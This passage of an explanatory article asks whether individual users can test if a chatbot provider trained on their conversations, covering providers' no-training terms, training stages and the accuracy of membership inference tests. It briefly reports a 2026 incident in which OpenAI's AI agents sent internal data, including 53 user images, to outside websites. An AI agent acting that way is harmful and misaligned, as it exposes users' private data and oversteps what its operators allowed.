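# Can individual users audit whether a language model provider trained on their conversations?

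## What do providers promise, and how could a conversation end up in a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to fit an enormous collection of examples. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The companies that run these chatbots, called providers, keep logs of what people type. The logs are useful for training because they show what users ask for and where the model fails, but they also contain medical histories, draft contracts and unpublished research. Providers therefore give some customers a no-training pledge, a statement that they will not use certain conversations to train their models. The pledge typically covers people who have opted out, business accounts, and programmers who use the model through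 an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the model and get text back.

A user who relies on such a pledge sees only the chat window, while the provider keeps the logs, the training sets and usually the weights. The user can only query the finished model and look for traces of the conversation. Computer scientists have built tests for such traces, often to measure how much training data leaked from models they had trained themselves. These tests are harder to apply to the models of a company that reveals little about its training, and what a positive result would prove depends on the wording of the pledge.

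### The terms

Providers generally train on consumer conversations by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues compared 28 policy documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until August 2025, when it announced a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. In September 2026, Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations unless the user objects.

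OpenAI "may use your content to train our models" if the content comes from an individual account, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users can opt out for new conversations, but earlier ones remain eligible for training. They can also use a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on while it remains temporary. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate control for training on full environments, which the ChatGPT setting does not affect.

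Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply in it.

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company does not train on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu or from the API unless the customer agrees, whereas data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. If a business customer has enabled feedback sharing, its members can click thumbs down in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and OpenAI then offers to collect the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. Account owners can separately choose to share evaluation and fine-tuning data. An employee may therefore believe that OpenAI won't train on a conversation when an administrator has already agreed to share it.

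The details below about the other developers date from 2025, and King and colleagues warn that such policies change often. Microsoft offered an opt-out and said that it removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers before training. Meta offered no clear way to opt out. The study is inconsistent about Google, because the researchers write in the text that Google gave users no clear way to opt out but record one in their summary table. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account. Anthropic kept chats for thirty days if the user had opted out and for five years otherwise.

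King and colleagues found that all six providers appeared to retain some chats indefinitely, mainly for trust-and-safety investigations or quality checks. Retaining a chat doesn't mean training on it, but in its consumer terms of autumn 2025, Anthropic also reserved the right to train on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user had opted out. Users may not learn that a system has flagged their conversations.

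A provider promises not to train on a conversation if the training setting was off when the user typed it, nobody rated a reply, no administrator opted in and, in some cases, no safety system flagged the contents. To show that a provider broke this promise, an auditor must first confirm that all these conditions were met.

### From the log to the weights

Suppose a user on a consumer account mentions, while chatting about holiday plans, that the spare key is under pot 47. The provider logs the message. Software then has to remove conversations from accounts that the provider has pledged not to train on. The provider can be selective about the rest, since ChatGPT alone had 700 million users in August 2025, and most chats may never be selected. Providers publish very little about how they choose. They may sample at random, prefer conversations that users rated, or look for subjects where the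 model is weak.

The next step is removing identifiers. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises to take personal identifiers out of training sets "wherever possible". This step would probably remove a phone number but might leave a sentence about a flowerpot.

People may read the conversation too. Constantin (2026) described a review operation at OpenAI in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), the reviewers see chats without usernames, although summaries from ChatGPT's memory feature can give them further context about the person. A reviewer's reading does not by itself change any model, but it may affect what is used to train one.

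After that, different stages of training leave very different traces of the text in the model.

The largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If a provider includes the conversation in this text as plain text, the model is trained to predict the user's own words, including the 47.

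Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the pretrained model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. The model trains on chosen conversations, but developers usually score it only on the reply and include the user's message as context, so training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting 47 unless the reply repeats it.

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning (RLFT), the model generates its own replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings often come from a second model, the reward model, which is trained on human feedback, such as a thumbs down, to score replies. A provider can therefore use a user's conversation to train the reward model without training the chatbot on the conversation's text.

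A provider can also use conversations to make synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. An existing model might write new answers to real prompts, or invent new prompts that resemble them. The synthetic text would keep the user's subject and perhaps a clever idea, but very likely not a specific detail like the flowerpot.

In ordinary speech, each of these is "training on my conversation", and a user who had opted out would have reason to complain about any of them. OpenAI's help page states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, but it doesn't specify which stage. The stage matters for an outside test because only some of the routes train the model to produce the user's exact words.

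### Reading the traces

Before choosing its next token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is called the log-probability. If the model gives "47" a 1% probability after the words "the spare key is under pot", the natural log-probability is about −4.6. At 5%, it is about −3.0. Researchers prefer logarithms because the probability of a longer string is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Some interfaces reveal log-probabilities. If an interface returns only text, the tester has to work from what the model writes.

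Membership inference is any test that infers from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The text can be something the user wrote anyway, or it can be a canary, which is a text the tester plants for the purpose, usually with a random code in it. The flowerpot sentence is a very small canary if the user picked its number at random from 1 to 100.

Suppose the user waits for the provider's next model, gives it the opening words and ranks all hundred numbers by log-probability, having decided beforehand to report training if 47 comes top. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that the model was not trained on the conversation. If it is true, the model has no information about the draw, so 47 has a one in a hundred chance of coming top. This is the test's false positive rate (FPR), the chance that it reports training when there was none. The true positive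 rate (TPR), or power, is the chance that it reports training when training did happen. The lottery fixes the FPR, but the TPR depends on how much of the sentence the model retained.

With a false positive rate of 1%, about ten in a thousand people who ran this test would get a false alarm even if the provider had kept its promise not to train on their conversations. Those ten would also be the most likely to post about their results.

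### Which claim is on trial?

Users who accuse a provider of training on their chats can be making different claims, and evidence for one does not support another.

The narrowest claim is that the provider trained on a particular user's conversation. The mathematician Andreas Thom raised it in September 2026, after OpenAI had announced a result on non-sofic groups, Thom's speciality. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge, Thom and colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT before the announcement. Thom became suspicious because the result showed a detailed command of methods that were not the obvious route to a solution. Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether the chats could have been in the training data, and said the answer dealt only with direct access to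 chats. OpenAI had earlier denied that its researchers or agents saw other mathematicians' work before publication, but said it could not fully rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped to improve its models.

Thom's suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the model could have learned the methods from earlier work by Thom and a colleague, Gábor Kun, which OpenAI acknowledged its result drew on heavily. A randomly drawn number is better evidence than a clever idea because nobody else would have come up with it. Even a proven case of this kind would not necessarily show a broken promise, since OpenAI's terms allow training on consumer chats by default.

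A provider can sometimes firmly deny training on a user's recent conversations, because a model cannot have trained on conversations that took place after its training data was complete. In a statement to Australia's ABC, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "impossible" that the last two months of Codex prompts from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had influenced the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted the statement on the social network Mathstodon, asked about all the earlier prompts. That seems the right question, because the date when the training data was complete cannot rule out the use of older conversations.

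A broader claim is that the provider generally trained on conversations covered by its pledge. Testing this doesn't require conclusive evidence from any single conversation. An auditor could plant canary codes in many opted-out or business accounts and test whether the model favours those codes more often than chance would predict. This comes closer to what the public wants to know because it would reveal a provider that routinely ignores opt-outs, but it would easily miss a fault that affected one account in a thousand.

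Users would most like confirmation that the provider kept its pledge, but that claim is also the hardest to establish. It requires showing that no covered conversation went into any model at any stage, including models that outsiders cannot query. A test that can provide fairly strong evidence of training may provide only weak evidence against it. Suppose the flowerpot test has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 20%, and a user starts out thinking it equally likely that the provider did or did not train on the conversation. If 47 comes top, the probability of training rises from 50% to about 95%. If it does not, the probability falls only to about 45%.

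### Two events of September 2026

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the company had found 53 instances in which images users had put into ChatGPT were posted to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. All came from users who had not opted out. OpenAI said that it excludes business data from training by default. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, the company also said that it removes account details before training and cannot link the images to user accounts.

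The leak confirms that real uploads from consumer accounts are in the systems where OpenAI trains and tests its models, which is part of the route from log to model. It does not show that any model learned from these 53 images, since an agent can copy a file even if its weights hold no trace of it. If all the images were eligible for training, as OpenAI says, the leak is consistent with its pledge. But if OpenAI cannot link the images to accounts, it can hardly have checked each user's settings. Presumably it inferred that the images were eligible because the dataset is supposed to contain only eligible chats. That inference assumes that the opt-out filter worked, which is what an auditor would want to check.

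Earlier in the month, on 9 and 10 September, users had complained about the opt-out itself. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which many people said they had turned off "Improve the model for everyone", ChatGPT's training switch, and later found it on again. One had noted the date. Another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

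An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports. Thomas Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, publicly answered a related complaint that users had to opt out both in the app and in a separate privacy portal. Sottiaux called this "flatly false" and said that either opt-out is enough. This reply does not establish whether the app setting stays as the user left it.

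These reports are conflicting recollections on a forum, so they are weak evidence of a fault and no evidence of intent. The AI Downside itself suggests that the setting may not survive some updates or changes of subscription. The reports also do not show that OpenAI trained on anything it had promised not to use. If the setting did change, though, OpenAI's systems would presumably have treated whatever the user typed next as eligible for training, and the company could have trained on it while believing that it was honouring every opt-out. If a canary planted in that account then turned up in a model, the user could not tell whether the provider had ignored the setting or the setting had lapsed. Anyone planting canaries in opted-out accounts would therefore need a dated record of the setting before and after each conversation.

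## How well does membership inference work on ordinary conversations?

Most people who worry about their chats haven't planted a code in them, but they can usually export their chat history, so they have the text that the provider may have trained on. Membership inference on such text relies on the expectation that a model predicts text from its training data slightly better than other text. The hard part is estimating how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

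### Four ways to score a text

The simplest score is the loss, the average log-probability of a text's tokens with the minus sign dropped. Suppose a user once sent a ten-token message about a ferret named Bismarck. The model gives eight of the tokens a probability of 50%, a ninth 1%, and the name 0.1%. The log-probabilities average about −1.71, so the loss is 1.71. In a loss-threshold test, the tester picks a cut-off and concludes that the model trained on any text with a lower loss. But a ten-token request to make an email more polite might have a probability of 50% at every token, for a loss of only 0.69. Any cut-off that flags the ferret message would then also flag the email request, even if the model had trained only on the ferret message.

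Min-K% averages only the least likely K% of the tokens. The theory is that unfamiliar text contains a few very surprising tokens, while text from the training data contains fewer. With K set to 20, the ferret message scores −5.76, the average of its two least likely tokens. Leaving out the easy words gives the name more weight, but a name can still score badly after training simply because it is unusual.

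A better approach is to compare the provider's model with a reference model, a similar one that did not train on the text. If the ferret message's average log-probability is −1.73 under the reference model and −1.71 under the provider's model, the difference is +0.02. Subtracting the reference score removes most of the effect of how easy or hard the message is for any model to predict. The remaining +0.02 might come from training on the message or from some other difference between the two models.

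The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many reference models, half with the message and half without. The tester records the message's loss under each model, then fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the rest. To get the score, the tester finds the message's loss under the provider's model and divides the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve. A ratio of 2 means that the observed loss is twice as likely if the message was in the training data as if it wasn't.

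All four scores need the log-probability of every token in the user's text. Anyone can compute this for a model whose weights are public. This is usually impossible for commercial models, because models behind an API typically return only the text they generate (Yi and Li, 2026, *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*). A reference comparison also requires a suitable second model, perhaps an older version that predates the chat. LiRA requires training dozens of new models on data like the provider's, which is far beyond any user's budget.

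A chatbot user therefore can't run any of these tests as designed, but the results still show how much of a trace training leaves. If a tester with much better access usually can't detect a single conversation in the training data, a user who sees only replies probably can't either.

### What one pass leaves behind

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested five attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The attacks mostly did little better than guessing, which left open whether they were poor or there was hardly anything to detect.

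In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale nobody had attempted before. They trained more than 4,000 models on public web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. They measured success mainly by AUROC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

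When the models saw each text once, in a dataset sized to suit the model, the AUROC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. However, larger models were easier to attack when all sizes trained on the same 8.3 million texts. Repetition helped the attack more clearly, raising the AUROC for a 44-million-weight model from 0.620 after one pass through all of the data to 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

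The most informative experiment so far comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026). It used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's next-token training with some of the text replaced. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's original model, which had seen the same data except for the replacements, served as the comparison.

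For the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, insertion raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, relative to the partner. That multiplies a token's probability by about 1.022, so a word that had a 5% chance would now have about 5.1%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. One exposure does leave a trace, then, but most scores barely pick it up:

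| Score | What the tester needs besides log-probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing | 0.519 |
| Min-K%, with K = 20 | Nothing | 0.527 |
| Comparison with the model as it was before this stage | That earlier model | 0.603 |
| Comparison with a run on the original data in another order | The full data and training recipe | 0.745 |
| Comparison with the twin | A run that no outsider would normally have | 0.767 |

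A conversation leaves a faint trace partly because it is a tiny share of what the model learns from. Each update in this run adjusted the weights to fit about 2.1 million tokens. A 500-token conversation would be about 1/4,200 of the tokens in one update, and the run made 23,852 updates. The model would also have learned much of the same material, such as how people ask for help with an email, from other people's conversations.

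Later training overwrites part of the trace. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%, but their initial effect was only about a quarter as large, because training is set up to make smaller adjustments as it proceeds. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents ended up about equally hard to detect.

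Here too, the test detects documents much more often when more copies are inserted. With the twin as reference and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 6% of research papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because there were only about a hundred pairs at each level. A user who pastes the same biography into every chat may leave a stronger trace than one who never repeats anything, provided all the copies are used in training.

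The chatbot's later training weakens the evidence but does not erase it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official supervised and reinforcement learning stages, using the same data for each. Afterward, 89% of the average effect remained, and the AUROC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697.

This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers placed each document at the start of a training window, which may have made detection easier. Commercial models are much larger and might memorise more from one exposure, but they also train on far more data. Hayes and colleagues' results give no simple rule for which effect is stronger.

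### From a good average to an accusation

The score with an AUROC of 0.767 caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents when Banaei and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of the outside documents crossed it. Adjusting each score for the noise in that document's tokens raised this to 8.8%. Loss, Min-K% and the other scores without a reference model caught at most 1.6%, compared with 1% for guessing.

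The AUROC hides this because it averages over all possible thresholds, including those where the test would accuse half of all innocent providers. Small advantages in the middle of the range add up to a respectable average. An accuser needs a threshold that texts outside the training data almost never cross, and at that end of the range their scores overlap almost completely with those of training texts. Accuracy misleads in a similar way if researchers measure it on a test set that is half training data. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) objects that this balance does not reflect real conditions.

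The reliability of a positive result depends on what share of the tested conversations were in the training data. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 5% of the conversations were in the training data, about 17% of the positive results would be correct. If only 0.2% were, which is roughly the share of text that Banaei and colleagues replaced, less than 1% of the positive results would be correct.

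Even a correct detection can be a matter of luck. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same half a million texts, changing only their random order. The AUROC stayed close to 0.752. But with the threshold set at an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 runs, even though the model had trained on those texts every time. A user has only one model to test, so they can't tell whether a different training order would have changed the verdict.

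Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were much easier to detect than research papers. This is encouraging for chats, because many are short and some probably resemble these posts more than they resemble papers. Using a separate threshold for these posts, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of those in the training data at an FPR of 1%. However, this result required the twin and a supply of similar posts from outside the training data. The later chatbot training also reduced the AUROC for these posts from 0.962 to 0.745, so anyone testing a chatbot could expect 0.745 at best.

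### Tests that need only the replies

A chatbot user can still test the model by asking it questions. The user could blank out a name in an old message and ask the model to fill it in, give the model the opening of the message and see whether it continues in the same words, or mix the message with three paraphrases and ask which is the original. The user should run these tests from a fresh account with memory switched off, because otherwise the chatbot might look up the name in its notes on earlier chats.

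*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested these three methods and a new ranking method on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AUROC was about 0.5 for all of them. The researchers did not know what the models had trained on, so they assumed that papers and Wikipedia articles from 2020 were in the training data and that versions from late 2024 or 2025 were not. Some of these labels may be wrong. The old and new versions of a Wikipedia article may also share a lot of text, which would make them hard to tell apart even with a good test. These problems weaken the result as evidence against text-only tests, but it still gives no reason to trust them.

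Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, reported a much better average AUROC of 0.873. They had GPT-4 turn each text into four multiple-choice questions and counted the text as training data if the model got at least two right. They knew which texts were training data because they had fine-tuned the models themselves on a small dataset containing half of the texts. Detecting those texts is far easier than detecting one chat in a provider's training run. Their rule is also lenient, because a model guessing at random among four options would get two or more questions right about 26% of the time.

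*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) makes the strongest claim for commercial models. Its method estimates word probabilities from generated text alone. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the method had an average true positive rate of 42% at a false positive rate of 5%. This is hard to reconcile with Janicki and colleagues' result, although the methods and models differ.

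The 42% figure isn't a reliable estimate for private chats. The companies don't publish their training sets, so outsiders have to assume which texts were in them when labeling the test data. If the texts they assumed were in the training data were well-known public ones, the models may have seen many copies of each, whereas a private chat normally exists only once. Even if the figure did apply to private chats, with 1% of a user's chats in the training data, only about 8% of the chats the test flagged would actually have been in that data.

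The trace is also so small that it is hard to detect by estimating probabilities from replies. In principle, a user can give the model the same opening thousands of times and count how often a particular word comes next. In OLMo, one exposure raised a 5% chance to 5.1% on average. To distinguish the two with a sampling error half as large as the difference, the user would need about 150,000 replies for that one word. A text-only test has a realistic chance of working only where the model has learned something much more strongly than average.

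### Pooling a person's writing

Perhaps the user doesn't need to know which chat the provider used. User inference asks whether any of a person's text was in the training data, and it combines several samples of their writing to find out. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, designed a version in which the samples need not be the ones the model trained on, as long as the same person wrote them in a similar way. For m samples x₁ to xₘ, the score is

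T = (1/m) × Σ log( p_target(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ) )

where p_target(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to a sample and p_ref(xᵢ) is the probability under a reference model. This is the reference comparison from before, averaged over a person's writing. The test reports training if T exceeds a threshold.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on text from half of the users in each dataset and tested whether the score could separate them from the other half. It worked best on emails from the energy company Enron, with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was 0.66 for news articles, where each website counted as a "user", and 0.56 for Reddit comments. At an FPR of 1%, the test identified about 4% of users in the Enron and news datasets and 1.5% of Reddit users, so despite the high AUROC on Enron emails, it is not a safe basis for accusations there either.

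The Enron dataset had only 136 senders, compared with 5,194 Reddit users, so each sender supplied a much larger share of the training data. Emails also contain names and signatures that make a writer stand out. Kandpal and colleagues derived a limit that combines these two factors. If both models have learned their respective mixtures of writers perfectly, and the reference mixture leaves out only this user, the expected score is at most

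α × χ²

where α is the user's share of the data and χ² measures how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. With 68 Enron senders in the training half, the average share was about 1.5%. If a provider trained on equal amounts from a million users, each share would be one millionth, and the limit would be nearly 15,000 times lower for an equally distinctive writer. The formula leaves out one thing that could help the user, because a real model may memorise an odd phrase outright instead of just learning how often people write that way.

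The experimental results are consistent with this. When the researchers gave artificial news "users" a shared phrase, the AUROC was 0.77 with 100 training documents per user and fell almost to chance with five. For ordinary news sites, giving the tester 50 documents instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.68. A long chat history therefore helps a user less than it seems if the provider trained on only a few of the chats.

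User inference has another weakness as a test of whether a provider kept a no-training pledge. It responds to a person's style and subjects regardless of where the model learned them. A novelist with a public blog could get a positive result because the provider trained on the blog, even if it never trained on the novelist's chats.

Pooling works much better when the tester has the actual texts and good comparisons. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false positive rate when the twin was the reference, and 87 pairs when the earlier version of the model was. Some users have that many chats, but each chat would have to be matched with a text of the same kind and difficulty that was certainly not in the training data.

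Without such partners, pooling can falsely indicate, with high confidence, that a provider trained on a user's text. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still became easier to predict, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other research papers. That was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a paper. When they compared 13 of the papers they hadn't inserted with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. A nurse who tested years of chats about ward rotas might get a similar false positive because the provider had trained on other nurses' chats.

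## Why is the false positive rate unknown for ordinary text?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which texts the model had not trained on, so they could set a threshold that only 1% of those texts crossed. A nurse who tests a commercial chatbot can't do that. If the nurse publishes a positive result, the provider can reply that the test might have come out positive even if the model hadn't trained on the nurse's conversations, and the nurse can't say how likely that is. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no outsider can determine this false positive rate for ordinary text.

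### The number an accuser needs

To say exactly what the null hypothesis means, Zhang and colleagues imagine a provider that has collected a dataset containing a text x and then tosses a coin. On heads it deletes x, which leaves the dataset D₀, and on tails it keeps x. The null hypothesis is that the provider trained its model on D₀. The tester picks a statistic T(f, x), such as the loss of the model f on x, and a set S of values that will count as evidence of training. The false positive rate is then

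FPR = Pr [ T(f, x) ∈ S ], with f drawn from Train(D₀)

In this formula the text stays the same and the model varies. To measure the FPR, someone would have to train a model on D₀ many times, with fresh random choices each time, and count how often the test came back positive. An outsider knows neither D₀ nor the training recipe, and even someone who knew both would have to pay to train many new large models. Banaei and colleagues could compare the model they studied with a twin only because it was small and its developer had published the data.

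Testers usually keep the one existing model and vary the text instead. They collect a set X of texts that the model can't have trained on, and report the share of them that the test flags:

Estimated FPR = Pr [ T(f, x′) ∈ S ], with x′ drawn from X

Running the test on other texts outside the training data gives an estimate of the false positive rate (FPR) that is easy to compute but can be badly wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the test reports that a model trained on a text if its loss on that text is below 0.5. A model that has not trained on text x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, depending on the training run. Its loss on every other text outside the training data is always 1. Over many training runs without x, the test would wrongly report training on x half the time, so the true FPR is 1/2. A tester who tries the other texts on the existing model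 sees a loss of 1 every time and estimates an FPR of 0.

Real losses are not this erratic, although Hayes and colleagues found that reordering the training data could change whether a text was classified as part of it. The odd text would also matter less if x were drawn at random from X, because a tester would rarely draw it. Researchers trying to make the estimate valid therefore look for comparison texts so similar to x that x could have been one of them.

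### Comparison texts from another time

Texts written after the training data was complete are the obvious choice for comparison, but they differ from older texts in ways unrelated to training, a problem called distribution shift. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured this shift with "blind" tests that never query a model. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training data and pages about events from 2023 onwards as the comparison. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack caught 43.2% of the training texts, looking for dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words caught 94.7%.

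Blind tests beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. One benchmark used old books from Project Gutenberg, matched by publication year. But Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, for example by changing the ending of a web link from .htm to .html. Using such details, a blind test identified 55.1% of the training books at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.

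A blind test shows only that the two groups of text can be told apart. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a membership score also responds to the difference. The paper compared Wikipedia passages from the held-out portion of the Pile, a public dataset, with later Wikipedia text. Pythia models had trained on neither group, yet the score, Min-K%, separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.7. When training and held-out passages came from the same period, its AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level.

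A user who compares chats from 2024 with chats from 2026 would face the same problem. The newer chats mention newer products, the user may have changed jobs, and the assistant's replies come from a different model.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about models for tables of data, describes a check in which the auditor repeats the whole comparison on a second model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the part of the difference that the second model doesn't show. A chat user could try this with an open-weight model released before the chats took place. If that model also predicts the 2024 chats better, the difference can't come from training on them. The opposite result is less informative, because the provider's newer model may predict those chats better simply because its training data covered more of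 2024.

Meeus and colleagues tried to shrink the time gap instead. For a model whose data ended in February 2023, they treated scientific papers from that month as possible training data and papers from March as the comparison. A small difference between the months remained. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or the name of a file for a conference whose deadline had just passed. Their blind test caught 2.7% of the February papers at an FPR of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best real attack.

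Zhang and colleagues object that even perfectly matched texts from before and after the cutoff would be of little use, because they would give an error rate only for texts from the last weeks before it. The provider may also have collected a particular source long before then, so a test of the final weeks would find nothing even if the provider had used everything older. The cutoff itself is inexact, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data is more recent than the official date. The problem is worse for chats, because providers don't publish which months of conversations they used for which stage of training.

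### Drafts that the author held back

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which tests a whole collection of texts at once by comparing it with texts the author never released. A novelist who suspects a provider of training on their book would give an arbiter, such as a court's expert, passages from the book and unpublished drafts of similar passages. The arbiter, who needs access to the model's loss, splits both sets in two. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every passage in the first halves and fits a weighted combination of the scores that separates published text from drafts. The arbiter then applies this formula to the second halves and runs a t-test on the results. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.

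Dataset inference detected training in all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 passages from each and a p-value threshold of 0.1. It raised no false alarms when Maini and colleagues compared two sets of held-out passages. But the Pile has an official held-out portion that resembles the rest, while a novelist might have only drafts to compare with the published book. Drafts are usually rougher, so a model might predict the book better without having trained on it, which could cause a false alarm.

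*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more favourable case. The researchers randomly split one blogger's posts into three groups, fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group, and ran dataset inference on the other two, neither of which the model had trained on. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, even though a text classifier could barely tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.52 to 0.59). The false positives may be partly due to the researchers taking between 5 and 25 passages from each post. The t-test treats these as independent evidence although they share a subject. Messages from one long chat would have the same problem.

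Zhang and colleagues also argue that the test can fail even if an author chose the published version at random. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a provider removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still predict the real text better than a copy with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the provider had trained on the books. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry with Leo across the whole web and training the model again.

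### What changes for a private chat

The Harry Potter objection mostly doesn't apply to private chats, because nobody reviews them or writes fan fiction about them. It can still apply when a chat leads to something that other people see, such as an essay that the user posts with the assistant's help, or a contract that the other party pastes into a chatbot after the user signs it. The objection about drafts also still applies, because people don't choose at random which version of a message to send.

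Chats also pose a problem that novels don't, because a model wrote about half the text. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) tested how machine-written text affects membership scores. Loss distinguished the training data of the model GPT-Neo from human-written Wikipedia text with an AUROC of 0.66. When the comparison texts were instead continuations written by another model, Llama 3.1, the AUROC fell to 0.20. This means that if one training text is paired with one machine-written text, the machine-written one looks more like training data about 80% of the time.

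This happens because a model writes by choosing probable words, and probable words raise the scores. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in theory, the best score for detecting training data is also the best score for detecting machine-written text. A user should therefore leave the assistant's replies out of the test, even though they are the part of the chat most likely to carry a trace of supervised fine-tuning.

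Near-copies are a more serious source of false alarms. People paste the same tenancy agreements, error messages and homework questions into chatbots, and many start from prompts they found online. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of near-copies with news articles that several websites had carried in slightly different versions. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and applied LiRA with a nominal FPR of 1%. When the training data contained a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7% of the time. Articles without near-copies caused false alarms at roughly the nominal rate.

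Liu and colleagues deleted the closest copies from the training data and retrained the model, but the less similar versions that remained still caused false alarms in 92% to 99% of cases at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original caused them in only 10% of cases, so overlap in wording seems to matter more than overlap in meaning.

If π is the share of untrained texts that have a near-copy in the training data, the overall rate is

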